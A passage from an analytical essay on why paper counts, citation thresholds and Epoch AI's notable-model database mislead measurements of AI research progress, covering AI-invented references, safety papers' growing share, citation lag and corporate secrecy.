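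The estimate depends on ordinary errors staying about as common as they were before ChatGPT. That assumption seems reasonable, because the unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose in all four collections. It also rose more in papers whose abstracts showed signs of AI writing.

Most of the increase in invented references came from papers that had a few among many real ones. On arXiv, the share of papers in which at least half the references had no match rose by only 0.1 percentage points. A historian therefore can't correct a count of papers by removing a small group of obvious fakes.

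Zhao and colleagues also found that, on arXiv, the last authors on papers with these references had published 62% fewer earlier papers than last authors on similar papers without them. Their output then grew 1.93 times as much as the comparison group's from the period before 2023 to 2025. This is what we would expect if AI tools were helping less experienced researchers write more papers, although the comparison can't prove that the tools caused the increase.

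Existing checks catch few of these invented references. An estimated 78.8% of those in papers sent to arXiv got past its moderators. Zhao and colleagues traced affected biology preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. Limiting a count to formal publications would therefore remove only some of the careless work.

ICLR used a program to find invented references in its 2026 submissions by checking the references against databases and the web. At least three people checked each flagged paper, and ICLR desk-rejected the papers confirmed to contain invented references. ICLR cites this as one reason for its unusually high number of desk rejections that year. A conference that starts such checks may accept fewer papers even if the research submitted to it hasn't changed.

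AI tools can also help researchers do more good work, so some of the extra papers may contain real advances. A volume count includes both these papers and the ones that nobody checked.

### Why landmarks per paper misleads

Dividing landmarks by papers doesn't correct for this growth. A conference might accept 500 papers one year and 5,000 some years later, with five landmarks each time. Its landmarks per thousand papers would fall from ten to one, even though the field gained as many landmarks as before.

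The meaning of the decline depends on where the other 4,500 papers came from. The conference may have started accepting papers that it used to reject, or researchers may have split the same amount of work into ten times as many papers. In either case, research is no less productive than before. But if ten times as many researchers are each working as hard as before, each landmark now takes ten times the effort, a serious loss of productivity.

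The ratio is one landmark per thousand papers in all these cases. To tell the cases apart, a historian would need to know how many researchers were involved, how long they worked or how much they spent. Dividing the number of landmarks by one of those figures would give a better measure of research productivity.

The ratio is even less useful when the selection rule fixes the number of landmarks. In 2026, ICLR gave test-of-time awards to two papers from its 2016 meeting. Suppose it also chooses two from 2017, when it accepted 198 papers, and eventually two from 2026, when it accepted 5,357. A historian who used the awards as landmarks would find about ten per thousand papers in 2017 and 0.4 in 2026. This 96% fall would depend only on the numbers of papers and awards, not on what the 2026 papers contain.

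Actual counts of landmarks can produce the same illusion. Stanford HAI's chart, which uses Epoch AI's data, shows 119 notable models for 2023 and 95 for 2025. Over the same period, the number of papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose from 6,619 to 12,249. Notable models per thousand papers therefore fell from 18 to about eight, mostly because there were more papers.

The comparison is rough because many notable models never appeared at a conference and Epoch AI may still add some from 2025. But AI systems became far more capable during those two years, so the ratio clearly does not mean that progress halved.

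### Shares of attention

Volume counts are more useful for measuring how researchers divide their attention among topics. If resubmissions and AI tools doubled the number of papers on every topic, each topic's share would stay the same. Shares are misleading if some topics grow artificially faster than others, for example because their papers are easier to write with AI. Even then, shares are usually more reliable than raw totals, because they remove the growth common to all topics.

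The AI Index reports this kind of share for computer science as a whole, where AI accounted for 40.9% of publications in OpenAlex in 2024. The number depends heavily on what the classifier counts as AI, but it shows that AI is now a large part of what computer scientists write about.

Publication records can also show how researchers in different areas work. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares five areas of AI using 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. It divides the papers into five-year periods and uses 12 measures of citations, collaboration and authors' careers.

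All five areas drew increasingly on other disciplines. Computer vision had the greatest academic impact, while research on human language developed relatively steadily. These comparisons are easier to check because they use a stated set of conferences. However, computer vision's high impact doesn't mean it has made the most progress, since large fields attract more citations.

### The growing share of AI safety papers

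AI safety, which includes research on preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, shows the strengths and limits of this method. A 2026 count covers all 55,794 papers accepted in the main programmes of ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and of NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, sorted the papers into four groups using their titles and abstracts.

The four groups were AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The compilers published the model's instructions and its reasoning for each safety paper, so others can check its classifications.

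| Year | Share on AI safety | Number on AI safety | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers grew 111-fold from 2019 to 2026, partly because the conferences grew. If safety had kept its 2019 share of papers, there would have been about 40 safety papers in 2026 instead of 999. Its share grew 25-fold, which is a better measure of how much attention moved to the subject.

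The 2019 share is based on only nine papers, though, so the growth since then is uncertain. If the model missed another nine that year, the share grew only about 12-fold. The rise from 1.5% in 2023 to 8.3% in 2026 is more reliable because the 2023 share is based on 101 papers.

Steady classification errors would probably make the growth look smaller than it was. If the model wrongly put 0.2% of all other papers in the safety group every year, those errors would account for about five of the group's nine papers in 2019, but only 22 of its 999 in 2026. Without them, the group's share of all papers would have grown about 55-fold.

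A larger danger is that errors became more common over time. Researchers now use safety terms more often, so the model might recognise a 2026 paper as safety research but miss a similar one from 2019. It might also include ordinary papers that mention safety because the subject is popular. But if the 2019 count is right, about 600 of the 999 papers counted in 2026 would have to be misclassified for the true growth to be only tenfold. Checking a random sample should easily reveal that many mistakes.

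Safety's share also depends on how safety is defined. The largest topic in the safety group is interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally, with 657 papers over the whole period. It overlaps with explainable AI, which the model placed in a different group. Moving all the interpretability papers to that group would reduce safety's share of the full collection from 4.2% to 3.0%.

Leaving NeurIPS out of the 2026 figures affects the share of safety papers much less than it affects the raw totals. If NeurIPS accepts 5,290 papers again and 6.1% of them are on safety, the same share as across the three conferences in 2025, the combined 2026 share would be 7.7%. If 10% are, it would be 8.8%. The table shows fewer accepted papers in 2026 than in 2025 only because it leaves NeurIPS out.

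Safety's share of accepted papers could also rise because reviewers came to like safety papers more, rather than because researchers wrote more of them. ICLR makes rejected submissions public, so someone could test this by sorting those papers in the same way. If safety's share of all submissions rose as fast as its share of accepted papers, reviewers' tastes would be an unlikely explanation.

The compilers also looked for connections to known safety organisations and funders. They found connections for five of the nine safety papers from 2019, and for 150 of the 954 from 2026 whose full text they could get. They may have missed some, but most of the growth seems to have come from researchers outside the specialist organisations.

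Even a perfect count of conference papers would miss much of the attention that safety receives, because a lot of safety research appears in preprints, company reports and blog posts instead. The collection has only nine papers on AI control, which aims to keep systems from doing harm even if they try to, and only five on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them.

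The growth in attention to safety also does not show that AI systems became safer. Researchers may have written more about safety because they had found better methods, because funding had increased or because the systems had become more dangerous.

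## Why are early and recent years hard to compare?

Growth in publishing affects a list of landmark results less than it affects a count of papers, but the list's early and recent entries are still hard to compare. People who compile these lists find early results mostly through textbooks, and they have to judge recent ones before other researchers have had time to cite them. The same selection rule can therefore work differently for different periods.

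### Thin coverage of early years

As of 13 June 2026, Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the page that explains which models its database covers, lists 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from 2010 onward. The database starts in 1950, so it averages about four models a year for the first 60 years and about 200 a year since then.

Machine learning grew, but these figures don't reliably measure by how much, because Epoch searched the two periods differently. It looks for new models as they come out, but for the years before 2010 it mainly took notable models from textbooks and reviews, without a systematic search. It describes its coverage of those years as "quite sparse", particularly outside deep learning.

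Coverage also improves within the later period. The database has 131 language models from 2010 to 2018 and 1,801 from 2018 onwards, a rise from about 16 to 210 a year. Epoch considers its coverage of the earlier group fair but less thorough, so some of this increase probably comes from better searching.

A search of the ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR proceedings finds no papers from the 1970s, because none of these conferences existed yet. The search also gains a new source in 2013, when ICLR began. Some of the papers that ICLR published would otherwise have gone to venues outside the search, so the number of papers found could rise that year without any change in the research.

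Several of Epoch's tests for notability are also easier for recent models to meet. No program from the 1960s had a million monthly users, and few early models probably cost a million dollars to train. Most early models have to qualify through citations, historical significance or a record result on a task of their time.

### Hindsight

Epoch's historical test relies largely on later influence, which favors early work on methods that eventually succeeded. A neural network that performed poorly in 1990 can qualify because successful systems later built on it. A rival method that worked better in 1990 but was a dead end has no famous later work citing it. If that rival had come to dominate the field, textbooks would cover its early history in more detail, and the database would probably have different early entries.

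Hindsight helps trace where today's systems came from, but it makes it harder to measure how fast the field moved in 1990. A method that halved the error rate at the time was progress even if everyone later abandoned it.

Nobody yet knows which models from 2025 will influence later work, so Epoch has to rely on what it can already observe, such as benchmark scores, training costs and numbers of users. Many of these models may soon be forgotten. A chart of notable models therefore includes only the models still remembered from early decades but nearly all the candidates from recent years, which exaggerates the growth.

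### Citation lag

Citation lag has the opposite effect because it excludes recent work. A paper that gains 1,000 citations a year reaches 1,000 after one year and 5,000 after five. A count at the end of 2026 could include such papers from as late as the end of 2025 if the threshold were 1,000 citations, but only up to the end of 2021 if it were 5,000.

Not all important papers gain citations at the same rate. Imagine that a field produces ten important papers every January. One gains 5,000 citations a year, three gain 2,500 and six gain 1,000. At the end of 2026, these papers would have reached each threshold:

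| Published in January | At least 1,000 citations | At least 5,000 citations |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10 | 10 |
| 2022 | 10 | 10 |
| 2023 | 10 | 4 |
| 2024 | 10 | 4 |
| 2025 | 10 | 4 |
| 2026 | 10 | 1 |

The research is perfectly steady, but the stricter rule makes it look as if important papers had almost stopped by 2026.

The 2020 paper on diffusion models, which fell short of 5,000 citations in BenchCouncil's figures, would have passed a threshold of 1,000.

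Epoch's database still includes some models from the latest years despite citation lag, because a model can also qualify through its cost, number of users or performance. But companies can meet the cost and user criteria much more easily than universities. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) shows 55 notable models from industry in 2024 and none from academia. It says the zero should be interpreted with caution, partly because academic papers can take years to become prominent.

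Lag probably doesn't fully explain that zero. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) shows 15 academic models for 2023, even though 2023 was just as recent when that report came out.

### When Epoch raised its citation threshold

Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited in February 2024, counts a system as highly cited if it has over 1,000 citations. Epoch's *Inclusion* page, whose figures are from June 2026, requires over 5,000.

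Epoch AI probably raised its threshold between June 2025 and June 2026. An Epoch AI page with text from June 2025 still gives the lower threshold. Epoch AI's *Changelog* has entries for June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025, but none mentions a new threshold, which suggests the change came later.

This dating is uncertain because Epoch doesn't update all its pages together. Epoch AI's *AI Models*, the main page for the database, still gives the threshold as 1,000 but describes a collection of over 3,500 models. The collection had 3,545 in June 2026, so both rules apparently appeared on the site at about the same time. The June 2025 page could also have been out of date. The only firm limits on the date are February 2024 and June 2026.

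Two people who download "notable models" a year apart could correctly report different totals for 2018 because different rules applied to their copies. Anyone using the data should therefore check which rule applied to theirs.

### Citation inflation

Epoch doesn't explain why it raised the threshold, but citation inflation is one good reason. Papers now collect more citations than they used to, because researchers publish more papers and each paper has more references.

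Pan, Petersen and colleagues (2016), in *The Memory of Science*, measured both causes using 32.6 million publications from 1965 to 2012. In the natural sciences, the number of papers grew by about 3.3% a year and references per paper by 1.8%. The total supply of citations is the number of papers multiplied by references per paper, so its growth rate is roughly the sum of those two rates. The measured total grew by 5.6% a year, doubling about every 12 years.

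The journal *Nature* has published roughly the same number of papers each year for decades, so the growth in the number of citations it gives out comes mostly from longer reference lists. According to *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), the average *Nature* article had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020.

Citation inflation has probably been faster in AI. The AI Index's total of publications grew by 9% a year. At that rate, the number of citations would double every eight years even if reference lists stayed the same length.

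Citation inflation makes later papers more likely to meet a fixed threshold. Pan and colleagues found that the top 1% of papers from 1965 had at least 50 citations after five years, while the top 1% from 2000 had at least 100. A threshold of 100 would therefore select 1% of the papers from 2000 but a smaller share of those from 1965, and a historian could mistake the difference for an improvement in research.

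Using the same citation threshold for every year tends to favor papers from the middle of the period, and raising the threshold shortens the list without removing this bias. For many years, there were fewer new papers to cite the older ones, although researchers still cite the famous ones today. The newest papers haven't had time to accumulate citations. The year with the most papers above the threshold may therefore move later each time someone repeats the count.

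Inflation can't easily justify a fivefold increase either. At 9% a year, the supply of citations would take about 19 years to grow fivefold, but Epoch changed its rule within two and a half years. A simpler explanation is that 1,000 citations was no longer a very selective threshold. In Ma and colleagues' comparison of conferences, 2.9% of ICLR papers had at least 1,000 citations. If the same share of ICLR's 5,357 papers from 2026 eventually reach that number, that one meeting will have produced about 155 such papers.

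### Why past totals change

Stanford HAI publishes counts from Epoch's database every year, and the totals for past years keep changing. The table compares the 2023 through 2026 editions. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) called the models "significant" systems.

| Year of release | 2023 edition | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 38 | – | 86 | 91 |
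| 2023 | – | 89 | 105 | 119 |
| 2024 | – | – | 61 | 98 |
| 2025 | – | – | – | 95 |

Epoch AI's count of notable models from 2022 more than doubled in two years, long after the models had come out. Part of the increase probably came from work on the database. In October 2023, Epoch AI reviewed its entries to find models that it should have marked as notable, and that autumn it planned to add 1,000 more systems. It also updates citation counts every month, so an old model can become notable when its paper passes the citation threshold.

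These revisions can change the trend that a chart shows. The 2025 edition showed a 42% fall in notable models, from 105 in 2023 to 61 in 2024. Stanford HAI suggested that larger training runs, more complex technology and the difficulty of finding new approaches might explain the fall. In the 2026 edition, the fall is 18%, from 119 to 98. More than half of the original drop was due to models that had not yet been added to the database.

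The 2026 edition reports another decline, from 98 models in 2024 to 95 in 2025. A difference of three is weak evidence of a real decline, since the 2024 total rose by 37 between snapshots taken eleven months apart.

Comparing counts from different editions can reverse a trend. The Next Web (2026) reported that China's count doubled from 15 to 30 in 2025 and that America's also grew. The 15 for 2024 is from the 2025 edition, while the 30 for 2025 is from the 2026 edition. Within the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI reports that both countries' counts fell. China's count for 2024 must therefore have risen from 15 to more than 30 between the two editions.

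Totals can also fall from one edition to the next. The 2025 edition shows 51 notable models for 2018, and the 2026 edition shows 37. The total for 2016 to 2020 fell from 285 to 259, while the total for every later year rose. A higher citation threshold would produce this pattern if many of the older models had qualified only through citations and Epoch was still adding recent ones. If so, the rule changed between March 2025 and February 2026. But the figures come from a chart that groups models by how developers released them, and Stanford HAI warns that Epoch hasn't classified every model this way, so missing classifications could explain some of the fall.

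### Two counts for 2025

Stanford HAI has published two different counts of notable models for 2025 under the same report title. The April 2026 PDF gives 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones, while the web version, *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), gives 59 and 35.

Stanford HAI doesn't explain the difference, but the web page probably uses a later snapshot of Epoch's database. The PDF uses one from 12 February 2026, and according to its footnote, Epoch continually adds new and historic models.

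Another number on the web page suggests a later revision. The April PDF compares the water used to run the model GPT-4o with the drinking water needs of 12 million people, while the web page has 1.2 million. A revised copy of the full report, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), also has 1.2 million and includes an identifier issued in June.

The larger counts, 59 and 35, are also hard to reconcile with the April data. Adding the nine models that the PDF lists for other countries gives 103, but the PDF's total for 2025 is 95. Stanford HAI counts a model once for each country where its authors work, so the sum could exceed the total, though a simpler explanation is that the larger counts came from a larger database.

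The choice of snapshot hardly affects a comparison between the two countries, because America has about 1.7 times as many models as China in both versions. It matters more when comparing years, because 59 is 18% higher than 50, and a difference that large could turn a small decline into growth.

### Fixed citation windows

One remedy for citation lag is to count only the citations each paper receives within a fixed period after publication, such as five years. A paper from 2010 then has no more time to collect citations than one from 2020. The historian also has to choose when the period starts, because starting at formal publication would give extra time to papers that had already circulated as preprints.

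*A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) describes an argument that a longer citation window makes measurements more accurate but less timely. At the end of 2026, a five-year window can cover only papers published by the end of 2021, so it leaves out everything published since ChatGPT's release.

A three-year window would add two more years, but researchers disagree about how well early citations predict later ones. *Predicting long-term publication impact* (2019) found that three years are enough for acceptable accuracy on average, though predictions are worse for papers with few early citations. *Which percentile-based approach should be preferred for calculating normalized citation impact values?* (2013) cites research that found low correlations between early citations and totals after 31 years, especially for highly cited papers.

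The more pessimistic finding matters more for a list of landmarks, which depends on a small number of exceptional papers. The 2019 study was meant for national assessments of research, where errors on individual papers can average out across a university. It argues that late-blooming papers are unlikely to be systematically more common at some universities than at others. But they could easily be more common in some decades.

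A fixed window also doesn't correct for citation inflation. Pan and colleagues used a five-year window for both 1965 and 2000, and the number of citations needed to reach the top 1% still doubled.

### Ranking papers within each year

Comparing papers only with others from the same year corrects for most of the inflation in citation counts. For example, a historian could select the top 1% of each year's papers by citations, whether the cutoff is 50 citations or 5,000.

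*Quantifying the distribution of editorial power and manuscript decision bias* (2017), a study of the journal *PLOS ONE*, uses a related method. It takes the logarithm of each paper's citations, subtracts the average for papers from the same year and subject, and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the values in that group are. The result shows how heavily a paper is cited relative to its contemporaries. Even so, the study excluded its newest year, 2015, from one analysis because citations from that year didn't yet follow the usual pattern.

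Ranking papers within each year identifies the ones that stood out at the time, but it can't show whether one year produced more important work than another. A top-ten list has ten papers every year, however important they are, and the size of the top 1% depends only on the number of papers. For ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together, the top 1% would be 27 papers in 2019 and 122 in 2025.

Pan and colleagues propose adjusting citations for inflation instead, much as economists adjust prices. If the total number of citations doubled between two periods, 2,000 citations in the later period would count as 1,000 in the earlier one. With a fixed threshold for adjusted citations, the number of landmarks could still vary from year to year. But the result depends on which literature the historian uses to measure inflation, since AI has grown much faster than science as a whole.

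### Frozen snapshots and missing years

A frozen snapshot is a dated, unchanging copy of a database. Using one makes a count repeatable and prevents the mistake in The Next Web's comparison. Epoch's older guide describes an automatic backup on the first day of each month, but people who download the public data need to keep their own copies.

A frozen snapshot is still incomplete, especially for its newest years. One partial solution is to compare each year's total in the first edition that covered it, which shows notable models rising from 61 in 2024 to 95 in 2025, an increase of 56%. Within the 2026 snapshot alone, the total fell by 3% between those years. The first comparison gives both years a similar amount of time to enter the database, but it is reliable only if Epoch searched equally hard and used the same rules both times. Neither comparison shows whether there were really more notable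 models in 2025 than in 2024.

The safest choice is to leave out the latest years. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, the total for 2024 rose by 61%, the total for 2023 by 13%, and those for 2022 and 2021 by 6% and 4%, so dropping the latest two or three years would avoid the largest additions. A list based only on a threshold of 5,000 citations would need a longer gap, probably five years or more. Either choice removes the years that people usually most want to know about. A new rule can also change the totals for older years, as it did for 2018.

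The early years will stay incomplete unless someone looks for the missing models. A historian can start the timeline later, perhaps in 2010, or in 2018 for language and vision models, where Epoch's coverage is best. To keep the earlier decades, the historian could read a sample of old proceedings in full and check how many of the qualifying models are already in the database. If the database had half of those from 1985 and nearly all of those from 2015, a simple correction would double the 1985 count. The check would still miss systems that don't appear in those proceedings.

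## What does the record miss when companies stop publishing?

Reading old proceedings can fill many of the gaps in the early years, but searching publications won't uncover a method that a company has kept secret. Companies now build most of the leading AI systems, so the recent record depends heavily on how much they choose to publish.

If a company posts a preprint without submitting it to a conference or journal, or describes a system in a technical report on its own website, a historian who accepts any source can still list the result. If a company holds a paper back for months, the result appears in the record with too late a date. Only complete secrecy keeps a method out of the record altogether, and even then the public may know about the system that uses it.

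### Startups without papers

In July 2026, Ioannidis and colleagues posted *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, a preprint covering 317 unicorns, which are privately owned startups valued at $1 billion or more. They counted 2,077 papers led by the companies' staff, and more than half of the companies had no such papers.

The average is about 6.6 papers per company, and the median is zero. In 2025 alone, NeurIPS accepted more than twice the companies' combined total.

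These numbers are weaker evidence about leading research than they seem. The preprint excludes Google, whose researchers introduced the Transformer and BERT. It also leaves out blog posts and technical reports, which is how OpenAI released GPT-2 and GPT-4. Many AI unicorns probably sell products built on other companies' models, so they may have little research to publish, and a history of landmark results doesn't need papers from them. That history would have a large gap if one of the few startups that train leading models stopped publishing, but a total for 317 companies can't show whether that has happened.

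### Industry's share of conference papers

Conference papers give a broader picture because they include work from the big established companies. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman et al., 2026) used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS between 2014 and 2024. The share with at least one author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell noticeably, though it was still higher in 2024 than in 2014.

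A fall in industry's share of papers doesn't mean companies published fewer of them. Coakley and colleagues write at one point that the number of industry papers has declined, but their chart shows only percentages. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together accepted about 2.4 times as many papers in 2024 as in 2020. With that much growth, industry's share would have to drop by nearly 60% before the number of its papers fell. Universities may have expanded their output faster.

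The definition of an industry paper is also loose, because it includes university papers with a single company co-author. The researchers wanted a separate category for papers written entirely by company staff, but only 11 of the 400 papers they used to develop the method qualified, which was too few for testing.

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found a similar peak by looking at funding instead of authors. They searched the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences for corporate funders. The share with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies are moving to faster and cheaper channels, citing GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA, which appeared only on arXiv.

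Their data has a large gap because the database they used didn't include NeurIPS, so they used ICML instead. Acknowledgements also miss some corporate support, since authors don't always mention it. But Coakley and colleagues did include NeurIPS, and their measure, though different, peaks at about the same time, so the two together are more convincing than either alone.

Competition over chatbots doesn't easily explain the decline, because industry funding was already falling by 2022 and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. Gnewuch and Ruas mention other possible causes, namely cost cutting and the pandemic, which made people more used to preprints. Commercial secrecy may have become more important later.

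*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) examines papers from arXiv's AI section, and the number it collected grew from 12,520 in 2021 to 44,832 in 2025. Academic institutions still supplied the most papers, whereas we might expect companies to dominate if they had just moved there from conferences. Papers with both university and company authors were rarer than they would be if authors teamed up at random. These counts don't show who wrote the important papers.

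### Secrecy and delay

Paper counts can't show what companies decided not to publish, so the evidence for that comes mainly from journalists. For about a decade, technology companies recruited academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. But according to Semafor's early 2024 article *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, the release of ChatGPT led the top AI firms to start asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers.

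The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Papers faced tougher internal vetting, and those on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months before release.

When a laboratory starts delaying publication, its yearly paper count can fall and then recover even though its researchers are finishing papers at the same rate. Suppose a laboratory finishes 100 papers a year at a steady pace and starts holding each one for six months on 1 January. It will release only about 50 that year, because the papers it finishes from July onwards have to wait until the next. The year after, it will release 100 again.

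Measures of publication lag also leave out the time a company keeps a result private before announcing it. AlphaGo's lag is zero in the earlier table, although DeepMind had kept its victory quiet for months. If a company withholds a method for six months and another laboratory discovers and posts it in the meantime, a timeline will probably credit the second laboratory.

### Notable models and highly cited papers

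Companies produce most notable AI models but few of the most cited AI publications, according to two counts in the same Stanford HAI report. Companies working without universities produced 87 of the 95 notable models from 2025 (91.6%), while universities produced one on their own and five in collaboration with companies. Of the 100 most cited AI publications in each year, 17 came from industry in 2021, 19 in 2022 and six in 2024.

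Both records can be right because a model can count as notable for its cost, users or performance even if its developers never publish a paper about it. A highly cited paper has to be useful to other researchers. Universities can still write such papers about methods, datasets or open models, even if they can't afford to train a leading model.

OpenAI is the clearest example. It made 19 of the notable models from 2025, more than any other organisation, but it isn't among the 15 institutions in Stanford HAI's chart of highly cited publications from 2021 to 2024. The chart does include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Tencent and Baidu.

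Part of the gap also comes from how Stanford HAI sorts papers. It counts collaborations between companies and universities separately, so the six industry papers from 2024 don't include them. Google alone had seven papers in that year's top 100, so at least one must have been in another category. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) studied AI papers with public code and found that industry researchers appeared mostly in teams with academic researchers, and that these teams' papers and code were more successful than those of other groups.

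Companies' role in the most cited research is therefore larger than six papers suggest. But joint papers explain the fall since 2021 only if companies started writing more of their best papers with universities and fewer on their own.

The 2024 figure could also change. Stanford HAI warns that citation lag makes the top 100 shift over time, and the newest list is odd in at least one way, with Australia's papers jumping from two in 2023 to 14 in 2024. Some industry papers from 2024 may need another year or two to reach the list, but many would have to do so to bring the total back to 17.

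Neither record shows the share of leading work that bypasses venues. The most direct way to estimate it would be to check whether each notable model's developers ever published a paper on it at a conference or in a journal. For 2025, the share of models without such a paper could easily be a fifth or more, since OpenAI made a fifth of the models and, as Gnewuch and Ruas point out, publishes mostly through its own channels.

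### Open papers and closed models

The papers that do reach conferences have become more open. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of experimental papers with public code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. They estimate that other researchers could reproduce 64% of the 2024 papers, up from 28%, based on success rates from an earlier attempt to repeat published experiments. The estimate is shaky because the success rate for papers with both code and data comes from only seven papers.

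Developers of leading models have become less likely to share their training code. Of the 95 notable models from 2025, 80 were released without their training code and only four had open-source training code, according to Stanford HAI. In 2020, about as many models had open-source code as had unreleased code. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) also describes a study that found the industry was withholding key information.

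Judged by conference papers alone, AI research looks more transparent than ever, even in industry. Coakley and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the openness of the industry papers. Those still being published may be essentially academic work by company researchers with academic backgrounds, on subjects that no longer give their employers a competitive edge. If so, the conference record now documents more fully the research that companies don't mind sharing, but it isn't a representative sample of all their work.

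### Results that companies released themselves in 2026

Companies published some of the biggest results of 2026 directly. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with a researcher at Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

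On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, with its model Claude as author. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator (roughly, a well-behaved transformation) on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some smaller closed part of the space into itself. The paper gives a counterexample, so the answer is no. The mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that an internal model found the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

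Companies need journals less when a proof checker can certify that a proof is correct. But reviewers also try to judge whether the theorem is important and whether the right people got the credit, which a checker can't do.

These papers are also hard to count as progress in machine learning. They describe new mathematics, so a list of machine learning landmarks might leave them out. The advance in AI is the system that found the proof. A historian could cite the five-page paper about operators as evidence of what AI could do by December 2026, but would have no paper explaining how the system was built.

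Paper counts can also overstate progress, as OpenAI's other releases that autumn show. In October it published about 700 AI-generated mathematics papers at once. *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin criticised the release and warned that it could discourage young scholars. The release adds about 700 results to a count of papers, but it may be a single event in a history of AI capabilities, because OpenAI released the papers together and probably produced them with similar systems.

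### Evidence that companies still publish

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known exception to the trend. DeepSeek put it through peer review at *Nature*, which proves that journals can review a leading model if the company cooperates. One paper isn't enough to show that other companies are likely to follow.

Chinese companies as a group also seem to publish more than American ones. In Stanford HAI's figures for 2024, industry accounts for about 18% of China's AI publications and 24.6% of America's. But China publishes far more overall, so its companies produce about 3.2% of the world's AI publications and American companies about 1.8%.

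This comparison is rough, because many publications have no identifiable country and the industry shares leave out papers with unknown affiliations. But a historian who relied on publications could easily see more of the work done at Chinese companies than at American ones, and mistake the difference in openness for a difference in progress.

Company-funded papers are also more likely to be highly cited. Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of industry-funded papers had high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with public or non-profit funding and 2% of those with no funding.

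Those percentages exaggerate the difference because each is a group's h-index divided by its number of papers, and the h-index sets a different citation threshold for each group. The 4,801 industry-funded papers had an h-index of 570, meaning that 570 of them, or about 12%, had at least 570 citations each. Papers with public or non-profit funding had an h-index of 893, so they needed at least 893 citations to count as highly cited.

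The method also penalises large groups. If every industry-funded paper had four identical copies, the group would be five times as large but its h-index would rise much less than fivefold, so the percentage would fall even though the papers were just as good.

The medians don't have this problem, and they are still higher for industry. The median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and ten for those with no funding. Some of this gap probably reflects famous laboratories and useful software. For example, researchers who use Meta's PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building neural networks, cite its paper.

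High citation counts show that companies were still publishing influential work up to 2022, when this data ends. If company papers are more likely than others to become landmarks, and companies later published a few hundred fewer, a conference would have nearly as many papers but could lose a noticeable share of its future landmarks.

### Surveys of people who publish

Publication records can also determine whom researchers ask about the future of AI. In 2023, the research organisation AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading venues, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Katja Grace and colleagues reported the forecasts, which are now old, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

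Inviting experts by publication venue excludes a researcher who trains a leading model but publishes nothing, though it may include a student with one accepted paper. The method is still useful because anyone can check the rule, the organisers can't pick experts who agree with them, and papers usually list their authors' email addresses.

The people who drop out of a venue-based sample may be unusually influential. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* describes a 2025 paper that used data from nearly seven million publications to model who leaves universities for industry. Highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This compares two extremes and doesn't measure how many people leave. But if their new employers stop them from publishing, a venue-based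 survey will lose many highly cited researchers.

Underrepresenting company researchers in a survey skews the results more when they disagree more with other researchers. Suppose 60% of company researchers expect some milestone by 2035, compared with 30% of other researchers. If company researchers make up 10% of the sample but 30% of the field, the survey result will be 33% when the correct figure is 39%. That error of six percentage points is fairly small compared with the 30-point difference between the two groups.

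Changes over time are harder to interpret. If company researchers fell from 20% of the sample to 10% between two surveys, the overall figure would drop from 36% to 33% without anyone changing their mind. A change in the list of venues can have a similar effect. AI Impacts' previous survey, in 2022, drew only on authors from NeurIPS and ICML, so the fairest comparison between the two years uses only authors from those conferences.

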